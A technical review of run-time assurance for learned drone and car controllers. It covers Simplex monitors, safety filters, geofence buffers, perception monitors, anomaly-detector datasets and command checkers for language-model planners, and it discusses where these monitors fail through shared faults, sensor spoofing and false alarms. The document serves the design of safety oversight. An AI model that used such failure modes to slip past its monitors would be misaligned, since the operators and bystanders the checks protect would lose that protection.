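| SORA (acceptable means of compliance with a binding EU regulation) | No dedicated AI log | Operational volume, ground buffer and containment | Trained crew and procedures, in proportion to risk | From a declaration to third-party validation |
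| FAA Part 108 (proposed; final rule under review on 3 December) | Operator records and reports of certain safety events | Approved areas and right-of-way rules | Operations supervisor and flight coordinators | Manufacturer's declaration against accepted standards |
| UN Regulation No. 157 (binding where countries apply it) | Recorder of system activation and takeover requests | Road type and speed; risk-reducing manoeuvre | Driver able to take over on request | Audit, track tests and road tests |
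| IMO code for autonomous ships (voluntary version first; mandatory version planned for 2032) | Voyage data recorders, already compulsory on larger ships under existing rules | Defined operating conditions and fallback states | Human master, possibly ashore | Risk assessment and proof that the ship meets the code's goals |
| Directive 3000.09 (binding within the US Department of Defense) | Auditable data sources and design documents; no general flight-log format | Time and area of engagement; stop or seek instructions | Appropriate human judgment over the use of force | Software verification and realistic operational tests |

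## Design arguments for limiting what the AI can do

The simple functions that keep a drone inside its SORA operational volume are an example of run-time assurance. Engineers who choose this design accept that a learned model will sometimes be wrong, and try to show that its errors cannot cause a particular kind of harm. Their argument depends on the vehicle's structure and the physics of its motion, so they do not need to understand how the model produces its outputs.

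### How run-time assurance works

Run-time assurance treats an AI model as an untrusted function and places a monitor between it and the flight controller. When a routing model steers a parcel drone towards its next customer, the monitor checks each command against a switching rule. If a command fails the check, a backup controller takes over and, for example, brakes the drone to a hover.

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe a form of the rule that works in four steps:

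1. The routing model proposes a command, such as flying north at 20 metres a second.
2. The monitor predicts the drone's position and speed a fraction of a second after it starts to follow that command.
3. From that predicted state, the monitor simulates the backup manoeuvre. It checks that the drone would stay within its limits throughout and finish in a state it can hold, such as a hover inside the boundary.
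4. If the simulation succeeds, the command goes through. If it fails, the backup controller takes over immediately.

The third step is necessary because a vehicle can be within its limits when a crash is already unavoidable. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles an hour, which has not hit anything yet but cannot brake in time. The rule therefore has to test whether the vehicle will still be able to escape after the next command.

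Engineers can instead calculate all recoverable states before the flight, so the monitor only has to check whether the predicted state is among them. This saves onboard computing, but the calculation becomes intractable for complicated vehicles. Simulating the backup manoeuvre in flight avoids that problem, but the forecast becomes less reliable as the manoeuvre gets longer.

The rule must also determine when the model gets control back. If the model regains control as soon as the danger has passed, the drone may switch rapidly between model and backup near a boundary. Some designs therefore keep the backup in control until the drone reaches a set condition or a person returns control to the model.

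The US Air Force already uses run-time assurance to protect human pilots. In May 2016, a student in an F-16 passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor called three times for him to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) predicted a collision, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The pilot was the untrusted function in this case, and the system only had to compare the jet's path with the terrain, without detecting that he was unconscious.

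### From Simplex to an aviation standard

The computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered this approach with the Simplex architecture, which pairs a high-performance controller that engineers cannot fully verify with a simple one that they can verify. He set out the principle in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. In 2009 Stanley Bak, Sha and others moved the simple controller and the switch between the two controllers onto separate hardware, so that a crash of the main computer could not disable them.

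The standards organisation ASTM International then wrote a standard for drones, F3269. *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017) gives applicants a way to show an aviation authority that run-time assurance keeps a drone's flight behaviour acceptably safe. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), covers aircraft systems in general and presents run-time assurance as an alternative to design-time assurance. *ASTM F3269*, a paper by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, explains the thinking behind a revision of the standard. The group includes engineers from Boeing and the FAA.

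The ASTM standard still requires conventional evidence for the components that provide run-time assurance, which must themselves meet design assurance requirements. A developer who cannot trace a routing model's behaviour to written requirements must still trace the behaviour of the monitor, the switch and the backup. The main attraction of the design is that these components are much smaller pieces of software than the model.

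F3269 also allows for several backups, such as separate ones for avoiding other aircraft, the ground and no-fly zones. These backups can conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe a design that deals with the most critical threat first, as a pilot would, and may therefore cross a geofence to avoid hitting the ground. An integrated design could look for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it costs more and takes longer to develop.

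### What the guarantee assumes

If the drone starts in a state from which the backup is safe, and several assumptions hold, it will never break its limits, however badly the model is trained and even if its commands are random. This is because the monitor lets a command through only if the backup will still be safe afterwards. Otherwise the drone uses the backup, which is still safe from its current state.

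The monitor needs accurate measurements of the drone's position, speed and height, or a reliable limit on how wrong those measurements can be. If the position from satellite navigation drifts by 30 metres, the monitor enforces the boundary 30 metres from where it should be.

The mathematical model of the vehicle also has to be correct, or wrong by no more than the designer allowed for. For example, if the model assumes the vehicle can brake at 4 metres per second squared (m/s²) but a heavy parcel reduces that to 3 m/s², the calculated stopping distance will be too short.

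The system must have enough time to switch control away from the AI. The designer has to allow for the age of the sensor data, the interval between checks, the computation time and the time the motors need to respond. The total must also include deliberate delays, such as the one-second wait before hard braking in the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

The backup must be safe in every situation in which the rule could trigger it. Hovering is safe with a full battery, but with 30 seconds of charge left it only postpones the fall. Landing immediately may be the best choice over a field but the worst over a motorway. Hobbs and colleagues describe a way to use even an unreliable planner as the backup. The monitor checks each complete escape route the planner proposes and stores the latest valid one, which the vehicle follows if the planner later fails to find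 a new route.

Finally, designers must define the limits in terms of the harm they want to prevent. A geofence restricts where a vehicle can go, but it does not stop the vehicle from harming a child inside the permitted area.

Designers can widen the margins to allow for errors in these assumptions, but the backup will then intervene more often when nothing is wrong. The developers of Auto GCAS were so concerned about this that they ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, below doing no harm and not interfering. In a 1995 study, test pilots flew towards the ground and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The developers decided from the results that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. One pilot said that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to switch the system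 off.

### A filter instead of a switch

A switch replaces the model's command completely, which can be abrupt. A safety filter changes the command only as much as necessary. The designer defines a function h(x) of the vehicle's state x, which is at least zero in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The filter then solves a small optimisation problem at each step:

choose the command u closest to the model's command, such that dh/dt ≥ −a·h(x), with a > 0

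Let h be the remaining safety margin and dh/dt its rate of change. The margin may shrink no faster than a·h, where a is a positive constant, so dh/dt ≥ −a·h. A drone can therefore approach a boundary quickly when its margin is large, but it must slow down as the margin shrinks, and with no margin left it may not come any closer. Even if the drone always uses the fastest rate allowed, h falls as h(0)·e^(−at), which never reaches zero. Engineers call such an h a control barrier function.

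Take a drone that flies straight at a fence and can brake at 4 m/s². A suitable margin is the distance that would remain after an emergency stop:

h = d − v²/8

where d is the distance to the fence in metres and v the speed in metres a second. If u is the drone's acceleration, then dh/dt = −v(1 + u/4). With a = 0.5 and a speed of 20 metres a second, the filter requires u ≤ h/10 − 4. At 90 metres from the fence, h is 40, so the drone may hold its speed but not accelerate. If it is still doing 20 metres a second at 60 metres, it has to brake at 3 m/s² or more, and at 50 metres it needs the full 4. If the routing model already commands enough braking, the filter changes nothing.

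Much of the proof depends on the choice of h. If the designer had used the plain distance d, the filter would allow a speed of 20 m/s until the drone was 40 metres away and then require braking at 10 m/s², which this drone cannot achieve.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a related filter on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16. Their filter avoids the optimisation problem by mixing two commands:

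command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

The weight λ is close to 0 far from a limit and rises to 1 at the edge of the safe region. In September 2024 a human pilot flew 14 test scenarios over five flights and tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force. In one test, the filter kept the jet between 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot tried to push through both limits. In others, it held the jet alongside a geofence while he tried to roll towards the fence.

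Singletary and colleagues report success in every scenario, but the measured g-force exceeded its limits by fractions of a g. The filter capped the commanded g-force correctly, but the jet overshot the command because the filter's model of the control system was simpler than the real one. They say an extra margin or a better model would fix this. The jet also bobbed up and down near the altitude limits as control shifted between the pilot and the filter. A stronger filter would have reduced the bobbing by taking more control from the pilot.

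These flights show that the mathematics can work on a real aircraft with a very uncooperative controller. They did not test what happens when the filter's own sensors fail. Singletary heads a company that develops such safety software, so independent replication would be useful. In earlier trials, the team's filter stopped a quadrotor flying at over 100 kilometres an hour before it crossed a geofence.

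### How wide a geofence buffer must be

For a drone that can stop in the air, the buffer inside a geofence has to cover the distance it flies before it reacts, the distance it needs to brake, and the error in its position:

buffer = v·t + v²/(2b) + e

At a speed v of 20 metres a second, with a delay t of 0.5 seconds, braking b of 4 m/s² and a position error e of 5 metres, the buffer is 10 + 50 + 5 = 65 metres. The braking term grows with the square of the speed, so the drone needs only 22.5 metres at 10 metres a second but 225 at 40. A drone that slows down near a boundary can therefore use more of the airspace.

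The calculation is different for other backups. A fixed-wing drone cannot stop in the air and has to turn away. The radius of a level turn is v²/(g·tan φ), where v is the drone's speed, φ is the bank angle and g is gravitational acceleration. At 20 metres a second and a bank of 30 degrees, the radius is about 71 metres, which replaces the 50 metres of braking distance. If the backup cuts the motors, the drone continues forwards as it falls. From a height of 100 metres, it falls for about 4.5 seconds and travels up to 90 metres forwards, ignoring air resistance. The buffer is then 105 metres, which is larger than for braking or turning.

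The calculation protects people only if the device that performs it still works when the rest of the drone fails. NASA's Langley Research Center developed Safeguard for this purpose. It is a small unit that operates independently of the autopilot and holds a map of where the drone must stay and what it must avoid. When Safeguard predicts that the drone is about to cross a boundary, it first gives a warning so that the autopilot or the operator can respond. If the drone continues, Safeguard can end the flight before it crosses the boundary.

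A unit independent of the autopilot protects against faulty routes, software crashes and absurd commands from a learned model, but some causes can make both fail together. Jamming or imitating satellite signals can make two separate receivers give a wrong position, and both units may lose power if they use the same battery.

### Turning policy into rules for routes

An operator's policy usually begins in ordinary language, such as "keep away from the school". A program cannot check compliance until someone specifies the place, the distance and the times. The rules below show how an operator could specify these for the parcel drone, using illustrative distances.

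| Policy in words | Rule that a program can check | What the check depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Keep away from the school | Every point on the route is at least 65 metres outside the school's boundary | A current map and a correct buffer |
| Always be able to get home | At every waypoint, the charge left covers the return flight plus a reserve | A sound estimate of energy use, including wind |
| Stay clear of obstacles | Every point on the route is at least 15 metres from any mapped obstacle | An obstacle map without gaps |
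| Deliver only to the customer | The drone may release the parcel only within 3 metres of the approved point and below a set height | True position and height |

The drone has to repeat some checks in flight, including the energy rule, because a plan that passes before take-off can fail later. Suppose the battery holds 300 watt-hours. The outward flight needs 120, the delivery 15 and the return 100, and the operator wants a reserve of 60. The total is 295, so the plan passes. If a headwind then raises the return to 110, the total becomes 305 and the drone should turn back before it reaches the customer.

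Engineers can write such rules in a monitoring language like RTLola, developed at Germany's CISPA Helmholtz Center. RTLola treats each sensor as a stream of time-stamped values. An engineer defines new streams from these, such as the average speed over the past five seconds, and adds triggers, such as "height above 120 metres". The RTLola tools can work out before the flight how much memory a monitor will need, which is useful on a small onboard computer.

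Runtime monitors are well suited to checking operational limits. *Stream Runtime Monitoring on UAS* (2018) suggests using them to check the height, speed and location limits in what were then proposed European drone rules. The paper also argues that systems often fail because people specified the requirements incorrectly or incompletely, even though the software does what they specified. A monitor based on those requirements will have the same errors. For example, if the operator's map omits a new nursery, the monitor will allow a route over it.

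The same method can check plans from a language model. An operator might write "deliver the medicine first, then photograph the roof", and the model would turn this into a sequence of steps. A separate program accepts only steps from a fixed list, such as fly to a point, hover, photograph, release and return, and then checks the whole sequence against the route rules. If a step breaks a rule, the program can send the plan back to the model with the reason. After a set number of failures, the drone follows a default plan or stays on the ground.

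In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose using large general-purpose models to assist with perception and planning, but not to control the vehicle directly. Other software would check the models' outputs wherever correctness can be formally defined, and a Simplex layer would handle failures during operation. The paper is a research agenda that argues for this design but does not measure how many dangerous plans the design would stop.

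Language models can also help write the rules, but this is riskier than it may seem. If a model translates "keep away from the school" into a boundary around the wrong building, the checker will still enforce that boundary. Zheng and colleagues therefore want engineers to check generated rules against the original requirements and the system's observed behaviour.

A rule about symbols also depends on the symbols being true. The checker can enforce "release the parcel only if the pad is clear", but on the parcel drone it gets the value of "pad is clear" from the perception model.

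### The missing check for "is the pad clear?"

Dario and colleagues explain that a traditional monitor can check a system through redundant sources of observation, but that complex vision tasks have no straightforward alternative to deep neural networks. For example, no simple instrument can detect whether a child is on the mat.

The backup is easy here, because the drone can keep the parcel and climb, but deciding when to use it is hard. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) warns that the switching logic may have to make decisions under uncertainty and may itself need machine learning. The whole scheme then becomes at least as hard to assure as the function it was meant to contain. A second neural network can still catch some of the first one's errors, but its developer needs the same kind of evidence about data and tests that run-time assurance was supposed to make unnecessary.

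Designers can replace the question with a simpler one. A lidar can test whether anything sticks up from the mat by more than, say, 15 centimetres, without identifying it. This would detect a standing child, a bicycle or a bucket. It might miss a baby lying on a blanket, and tall grass would cause false alarms. The test is useful because engineers can describe exactly what it covers, but it leaves part of the original danger unchecked.

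Design can also limit the harm from a wrong answer by the AI. A 2-kilogram parcel that falls 3 metres lands with about 59 joules of energy. If the drone lowers it on a line at 0.5 metres a second, it lands with 0.25 joules. A winch with a fixed maximum speed limits the impact even when the perception model fails to detect a child. The line could still tangle around someone, and the drone itself could fall.

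### Synergistic Simplex

Research on driverless cars has taken the simpler question furthest. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, build on an earlier design called Perception Simplex. In that design, a learned model drives the car while a separate safety layer looks for obstacles with lidar and a conventional geometric algorithm. Mathematical analysis of the algorithm shows that it must detect an obstacle at distance x if the obstacle's height y satisfies:

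y ≥ k·x + b

The constants k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm's settings. With invented values of k = 0.01 and b = 0.2 metres, the safety layer is certain to detect a half-metre obstacle within 30 metres. A car that reacts in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s² can stop within 30 metres at speeds up to about 58 km/h, so that would be its highest guaranteed safe speed for such obstacles.

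Perception Simplex detects only the presence of obstacles, and its only response is to stop. It cannot tell which lane an obstacle is in, so it may brake for a car parked safely in the next lane. The learned model detects lanes, but safety standards traditionally exclude such unverified outputs from the safety layer.

Synergistic Simplex relaxes this separation in two ways. When the safety layer detects an obstacle that the learned model missed, it can first send the obstacle's location to the model and request a new plan. It checks the new plan and stops the car if the plan is still unsafe. The safety layer may also use some of the model's outputs, such as lane positions. It brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for those in adjacent lanes and ignores those further away.

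Bansal and colleagues draw the software as a graph whose arrows show which function depends on which. The safety layer may use an output only if no path connects it with the obstacle detector being monitored. If both relied on the same earlier processing step, a fault there could disable the detector and its monitor together. The paper also excludes functions that come after the detector, because they would create a loop that its analysis does not cover.

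Under these conditions, a failure of the obstacle detector cannot lead to an unsafe plan as long as lane detection works. The guarantee assumes that the sensors work, that the vehicle starts in a state from which it can stop, and that it stays within its safe speed. It also assumes that obstacles are stationary or moving away, so it does not cover a child who runs into the road.

If lane detection and obstacle detection both fail, neither Simplex design guarantees safety, and the newer one, Synergistic Simplex, is riskier. If each fault has a 50% chance of passing along each connection in the graph, the chance of an unsafe plan is 75% with the learned model alone, 62.5% with Synergistic Simplex and 50% with Perception Simplex. The newer design trades some protection against double faults for fewer unnecessary stops.

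How much this matters depends on how often the two functions fail together. The paper's definition of independence rules out one function feeding the other, but a common cause can still make both fail. In the tested system, a single end-to-end model produced both outputs from the same camera and lidar data. Glare or unfamiliar roadworks could plausibly cause errors in both at once, even though the graph has no path from one to the other.

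The team tested the use of lane information in the CARLA driving simulator, in clear daylight and without other traffic. To imitate a missed obstacle, they recorded the model's driving on an empty road and replayed it with an obstacle present. They ran each design ten times in each of two scenarios.

| Design | Obstacle in own lane: runs with a collision | Obstacle near the lane: runs with a collision | Obstacle near the lane: runs that finished the route |
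|---|---|---|---|
| Learned model alone | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex, lane information only | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, neither Simplex design finished the route, because each run ended once the car stopped. The researchers tested the request for a new plan in another simulator, nuPlan, where the car finished 29 of 39 runs. They have not yet tested both links together in one vehicle.

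Ten runs without a collision are weak evidence of safety by themselves, since a design that crashed in a quarter of such runs would still have about a 6% chance of completing ten without a crash. The safety claim depends on the proof and its assumptions. The experiment gives better evidence of how often each design stops the car unnecessarily. Perception Simplex did so in nine runs out of ten and Synergistic Simplex in three.

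On the parcel drone, the mat's position could serve the same purpose as the lanes. The perception model would find the mat, and the lidar would check for anything standing on it. If the model mistook a white paving slab for the mat, the lidar would check the wrong piece of ground and find it clear. The developer would therefore need evidence that the model locates mats reliably, which is a narrower task than recognising every possible hazard on them.

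### Bounding the model or assuring it

Engineers disagree about how much a developer needs to show about a model that runs under a monitor. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) argues for bounding the learned component with an architecture that prevents any unexpected behavior from affecting safety. Engineers can then concentrate on the architecture and, ideally, use formal methods to prove it correct.

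Bounding has a practical advantage when developers update their models often because, as Hobbs and colleagues point out, engineers do not have to verify the safety mechanism again after changing the main controller. They also note that commercial aviation requires catastrophic failures to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours, a rate that no feasible test of a neural network could demonstrate directly.

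Supporters of learning assurance can reply that this argument works only for dangers that a trusted monitor can measure. To detect the child on the mat, the developer has to trust some learned perception, and therefore needs evidence about its training data and its performance across the operational domain. They can add that a safe drone may be useless if its perception model is poor, because it will keep returning home with the parcel, and each extra flight brings more risk. Hobbs and colleagues partly agree, saying that run-time assurance should not replace all confidence in the main controller.

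The better approach depends on the harm. Bounding is more convincing for the risk of a drone leaving its operational volume, because engineers can measure the boundary, calculate the buffer and test the backup. Detailed evidence about the routing model would add little to that argument. For the risk of an occupied landing pad, the argument has to rely much more on learning assurance, with lidar checks and a slow winch to reduce the remaining risk.

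Even where both methods apply, a developer can multiply their failure rates only if the failures are independent. Suppose a perception model wrongly reports an occupied landing pad as clear once in 100 flight hours, and its monitor misses one in 1,000 of those errors. If the failures are independent, an error gets through once in 100,000 hours. But if a tenth of the model's errors happen in fog, where the monitor never works, an error gets through about once in 1,000 hours. To find out which figure is closer to the truth, engineers have to run the model and the monitor on the same inputs and count how often both are wrong.

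## Experiments with monitors for perception, routing and fault detection

Dario and colleagues tested three monitors for a perception model that finds the runway in pictures from a landing aircraft. They ran the monitors on the same pictures as the model and counted how many of the model's errors each monitor caught and how many correct answers it rejected.

### Three monitors on one runway detector

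The domain monitor checked whether the aircraft was within the operational design domain by comparing its position and tilt with a cone of normal approaches. The cone runs from 0.08 to 3 nautical miles from the runway and extends 4 degrees to either side. The monitor did not use the image, and it could not check the weather because the dataset has no weather data.

The out-of-distribution monitor measured each picture's brightness, colour saturation, amount of edges and entropy (how varied the pixel values are). It rejected a picture if any of these four values was extreme compared with the training set.

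An output monitor looks for signs that the model has got a given picture wrong. Dario and colleagues call this "out-of-model-scope" monitoring. They recorded the values in the network's last layer whenever the model gave a correct answer in training, and drew boundaries around groups of these values. In use, the monitor rejected an answer if the layer's values fell outside all the boundaries.

The model was YOLOv5-n, a small version of a popular object detector. The team trained it on 6,410 synthetic pictures of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 synthetic pictures of 79 others. They counted an answer as wrong if the model missed the runway, reported one that was not there, or drew a box that did not match the true runway closely enough. By this strict standard, the model was wrong on 20.2% of the test pictures.

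| Monitors in use | Errors caught (% of all pictures) | Errors passed (% of all pictures) | Correct answers rejected (% of all pictures) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 |
| Domain | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 |
| Out-of-distribution | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 |
| Output | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 |
| Domain and output | 7.4 | 12.7 | 20.3 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 |

The monitors mostly caught different errors, so together they caught almost half. They also rejected 39% of the correct answers.

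The three monitors together caught only slightly more errors than random rejection would have. They rejected 40.8% of all pictures and caught errors on 9.7% of the full set, while rejecting that many at random would have caught errors on about 8.2%. The model was still wrong on about 17.7% of the pictures they accepted. The output monitor alone rejected 10.6% of the pictures and caught almost twice as many errors as rejecting that many at random would have.

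This comparison is a little unfair to the domain monitor, which is meant to reject pictures from conditions the developer never approved, even if the model gets them right. But a passenger or parcel customer would experience the rejection the same way. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors make the system unavailable too often for safety-critical use.

A second experiment used test pictures degraded by excess brightness, two kinds of blur, fog or random noise, each at three strengths. The out-of-distribution monitor rejected nearly every picture with random noise, even at the lowest strength. It therefore caught all the errors but also discarded almost all the correct answers.

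It was less useful against frosted blur, which looks like frosted glass. With medium blur, the model was wrong on 38.6% of the pictures, and the out-of-distribution and output monitors together caught only 29% of those errors. A monitor that is very sensitive to one kind of damage can therefore miss most of the errors caused by another kind that harms the model just as much.

### A landing system that checks its own geometry

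A vision system can give a wrong answer even when the image looks normal, so another approach is to check whether the answer is physically possible. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, adapted a method that satellite navigation receivers use to detect faulty signals. A receiver that picks up more satellites than it needs can test whether all their signals agree on one position, and if they don't, at least one signal is wrong.

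Their model finds the four corners of a runway in a picture. For each corner it also predicts a standard deviation, which is its estimate of how large its own error is likely to be. The system then works as follows:

1. It calculates the aircraft position and tilt that best fit the four corners, and gives less weight to uncertain corners.
2. From that position, it calculates where the corners of the real runway should appear in the picture.
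3. It measures the gaps between these points and the model's corners, and divides each gap by the predicted standard deviation.
4. It squares the results and adds them up. If the total is too large, it rejects the answer.

Four corners give eight numbers, two for each corner. Position and tilt account for six, which leaves two spare numbers for the check. If the model's errors have the sizes it predicts and follow the usual bell curve, the total S follows a known distribution:

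probability that S exceeds t = e^(−t/2)

A developer who wants a false alarm on one picture in 1,000 would therefore set the limit t at about 13.8.

Valentin and colleagues trained and tested the system on the same public collection of runway pictures that Dario and colleagues used, with 1,261 pictures for validation. The average error was 0.5 to 0.8 pixels, depending on the network. To introduce a fault, the team shifted the far end of the runway by 184 metres in the model's answers, imitating a mistake they had seen the model make. They report that the totals for the faulty answers were clearly separate from the normal ones, but do not give a detection rate or a false-alarm rate. Because 184 metres is a large error, the experiment does not establish how well the check would detect a smaller one, such as 10 metres.

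The false-alarm rate also depends heavily on the predicted standard deviations. Valentin and colleagues found that the model slightly underestimates them and suggest increasing each by about 20%. Without that correction, S would be about 1.44 times too large, and the limit of 13.8 would produce false alarms on 0.83% of pictures instead of 0.1%.

The parcel drone could use the same check on its landing mat, which has four corners and a known size. The check would detect a badly misplaced corner but not a child standing in the middle of the mat, because the child does not change where the corners are.

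### What a false-alarm rate means over an hour

A false-alarm rate of 0.1% seems low, but a camera that takes 30 frames a second produces 108,000 frames an hour:

108,000 × 0.001 = 108 false alarms an hour

At 0.83%, there would be about 900. Developers often reduce the number by requiring several alarms in a row. If each frame were independent of the others, the chance of three consecutive false alarms would be 0.001³, or one in a billion:

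108,000 × 0.001³ ≈ 0.0001 false alarms an hour

That is about one in 9,000 hours of flight. But consecutive frames are almost identical. If glare from a wet patio causes a false alarm in one frame, the glare will usually still be there a thirtieth of a second later.

Suppose each false alarm has a 90% chance of continuing into the next frame, and the overall rate is still 0.1%. The 108 false alarms an hour then arrive in about 11 bursts, averaging 10 frames each. Four in five bursts last at least three frames, so almost nine alarms an hour remain, about 80,000 times as many as the calculation for independent frames predicted.

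Requiring 30 alarms in a row would reduce false alarms to about one every two hours, but it would delay each real warning by almost a second. If a child ran onto the mat two seconds before the parcel landed, the delay would use up almost half the available time.

Real errors are much rarer than this. If the perception model calls an occupied pad clear once in 100 flight hours, nine false alarms an hour would mean about 900 for every real error. People respond differently to an alarm that is almost always false, so a developer needs to measure alarms per flight hour on continuous flight recordings. Dario and colleagues judged each picture separately, so their results cannot be converted into alarms per hour or a delay in seconds.

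### Anomaly detectors and real flight faults

Researchers who build anomaly detectors have continuous flight records, but few of these contain real faults. They have most often used ALFA, a dataset of 47 fixed-wing drone flights totaling 79 minutes. The engine lost all power in 23 of the flights, and a control surface such as the rudder or an aileron jammed in others. These faults were caused deliberately, but on real aircraft in flight.

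*Diffuse to Detect* (2025) tests a newer detector on ALFA, built on a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to remove noise from data. The paper counts each fault as a single event and gives credit for alarms close to its start, because conventional scoring would penalise a detector for being one second late and give too much weight to long faults. This is a reasonable way to compare detectors, but the score does not measure how long an operator would wait for a warning. The 23 engine failures in ALFA total 362 seconds of flight, or about 16 seconds each, so a five-second delay would take up almost a third of the average record.

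The small number of examples also limits what a test on ALFA can prove. The rudder jammed to the left in just one flight, for nine seconds, so a detector can only score 0% or 100% on that fault.

The 79 minutes of data are also too few to show that a detector rarely raises false alarms. Even if all 79 minutes were normal flight and the detector raised no false alarms, it could still average as many as 2.3 an hour, at 95% confidence.

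*UAV-SEAD* (Kabaoglu and Sariel, 2026) presents a much larger set of real flights, with 1,396 flights by PX4 quadrotors totalling 52 hours. The researchers collected the logs while developing and operating the drones, and did not introduce any faults. Experts then marked the parts in which the drone's estimate of its own position or height did not match what it was really doing. They found no anomaly in 900 flights, totalling about 38 hours. A detector that raised no alarm in those hours would have a true false-alarm rate below about one in 13 hours, again at 95% confidence.

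Researchers usually introduce faults such as damaged propellers, failed motors and faulty sensors, and most earlier datasets concentrate on these. In UAV-SEAD, mechanical and electrical problems account for only 8% of the anomalous time, while errors in position data from sources such as camera-based tracking account for half. The flights were mostly indoors, where drones depend on such tracking, so the proportions would be different for a parcel drone outdoors. But they suggest that a detector with good results on broken propellers may have been trained on few examples of the faults a particular drone develops.

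Many of these anomalies are visible only when a detector compares several measurements. For example, rising altitude and falling thrust are each normal on their own, but a drone should not gain height steadily while its thrust decreases. In one flight, the distance sensor and the thrust both indicated a real change in height. The drone's estimator rejected the change as a bad reading, so the estimated height stayed the same, and a detector using only that estimate would have missed the change.

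Kabaoglu and Sariel warn that their labels do not mark exactly when an anomaly starts or ends, so the dataset is better for testing whether a detector finds an anomaly than how quickly it does. Accuracy is also a misleading score, because only about 5% of the flight time is anomalous and a detector that never raises an alarm is right about 95% of the time.

More than a third of the flights in UAV-SEAD contain something abnormal, far more than a commercial fleet could tolerate. Suppose a detector flags 95% of abnormal flights and 5% of normal ones. On flights like those in UAV-SEAD, about 91% of its alarms would be real. In a fleet where one flight in 1,000 is abnormal, only about 2% would be.

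*TGTV* (2026) notes that detectors also produce false alarms and misses because a reading that is normal in one phase of flight, such as climbing, may be abnormal in another, such as cruising. The paper also points out that most faults develop gradually. A test with a sudden engine failure therefore measures the easier part of the task, because there is no clear moment when a flight with a slowly wearing bearing stops being normal.

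### Rule checkers for learned planners

Tests of planners can count both the accidents a monitor prevents and the missions it ends. Lee (2026) did this in *Aero-VPA* for a small neural network (18 million parameters) that steers a simulated quadrotor through a forest. The network takes pictures and distances from a front camera and outputs a speed and direction. Lee, who works for the drone-software company SLING AI, ran it with PX4's flight software.

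The first version of the network learned by copying an expert planner that could see the whole map. On recorded flights its commands differed from the expert's by only about 0.02 metres a second, but it failed all 60 simulated missions. The network had learned to repeat its previous command. The recorded flights did not reveal this fault because an expert changes speed gradually, so repeating the previous command is nearly always right. When the network flew by itself, nothing corrected its mistakes.

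Lee improved the network by letting it fly and having the expert label the situations it got into. He then added what he calls a runtime shield, a set of rules with no learned parameters. The shield remembers obstacles that the camera saw in the past 15 seconds and limits the drone's speed towards them. It also restricts movement in directions the camera cannot see, and makes the drone retrace its path if it comes too close to something. Lee flew the same 180 missions with and without the shield:

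| Outcome | Without the shield | With the shield |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 38 | 94 |
| Crashed | 130 | 40 |
| Ran out of time | 5 | 42 |
| Failed in another way | 7 | 4 |

The shield reduced the number of crashes by 90. Completed missions accounted for most of the difference, but 37 more missions ran out of time. A timeout has no consequences in the simulator, but a real drone that is delayed among the trees until its battery is low has to land wherever it can.

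Even with the shield, more than one mission in five ended in a crash. The rules lacked the guarantee that run-time assurance can offer, because the shield's memory may not include an obstacle outside the camera's 73-degree view. In a pilot test of an earlier version, 10 of 11 crashes happened while the shield was in control, mostly because it moved the drone into obstacles beside or behind the camera. The results come from one simulator with motionless trees and an average speed of about 1.2 metres a second. Lee found similar gains for six versions of the network, so the benefit did not depend on a single training run.

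The best-documented test of planners based on large language models concerns a geofence. Ramos Silva and Burke (2026), in *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness*, connected language models to drones through a server that checks every command. In simulation, eleven models were told to fly to a point 50 kilometres away, well outside the permitted zone, five times with each of two autopilots. The models declined in 48 of the 110 trials. In the other 62, they sent the command and the server blocked it, so no drone left the zone.

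Only those 62 trials tested the checker, and they all repeated the same very obvious violation. A target two metres outside the boundary would be a harder test, because the result could depend on rounding, position error and the shape of the fence. Ramos Silva and Burke also placed a geofence just inside a netted cage and confirmed with real quadcopters that the server blocked commands to fly beyond it.

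The models completed between 75.9% and 100% of the ordinary flying missions. The study does not separate missions that failed because of the checker from those the model failed by itself, so it measures the checker's protection more clearly than its effect on ordinary missions.

In *PEACE*, Uysal, Kehrer and Panichella (2026) describe a system in which a language model writes a complete mission plan and a separate program checks each movement against rules before the autopilot receives it. If a movement exceeds the height limit, the program substitutes the highest permitted value and continues. If a movement crosses the geofence, the program rejects it and prompts the model for a new plan. The mission fails after a limited number of attempts. The team tested 108 instructions in simulation and reported the kinds of failure they saw, but not the rates.

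A drone that climbs to 120 metres when the operator asked for 150 completes its mission, but the photographs may not cover the whole roof. Rejecting the action instead is better for the operator in one respect, because the operator knows that something went wrong.

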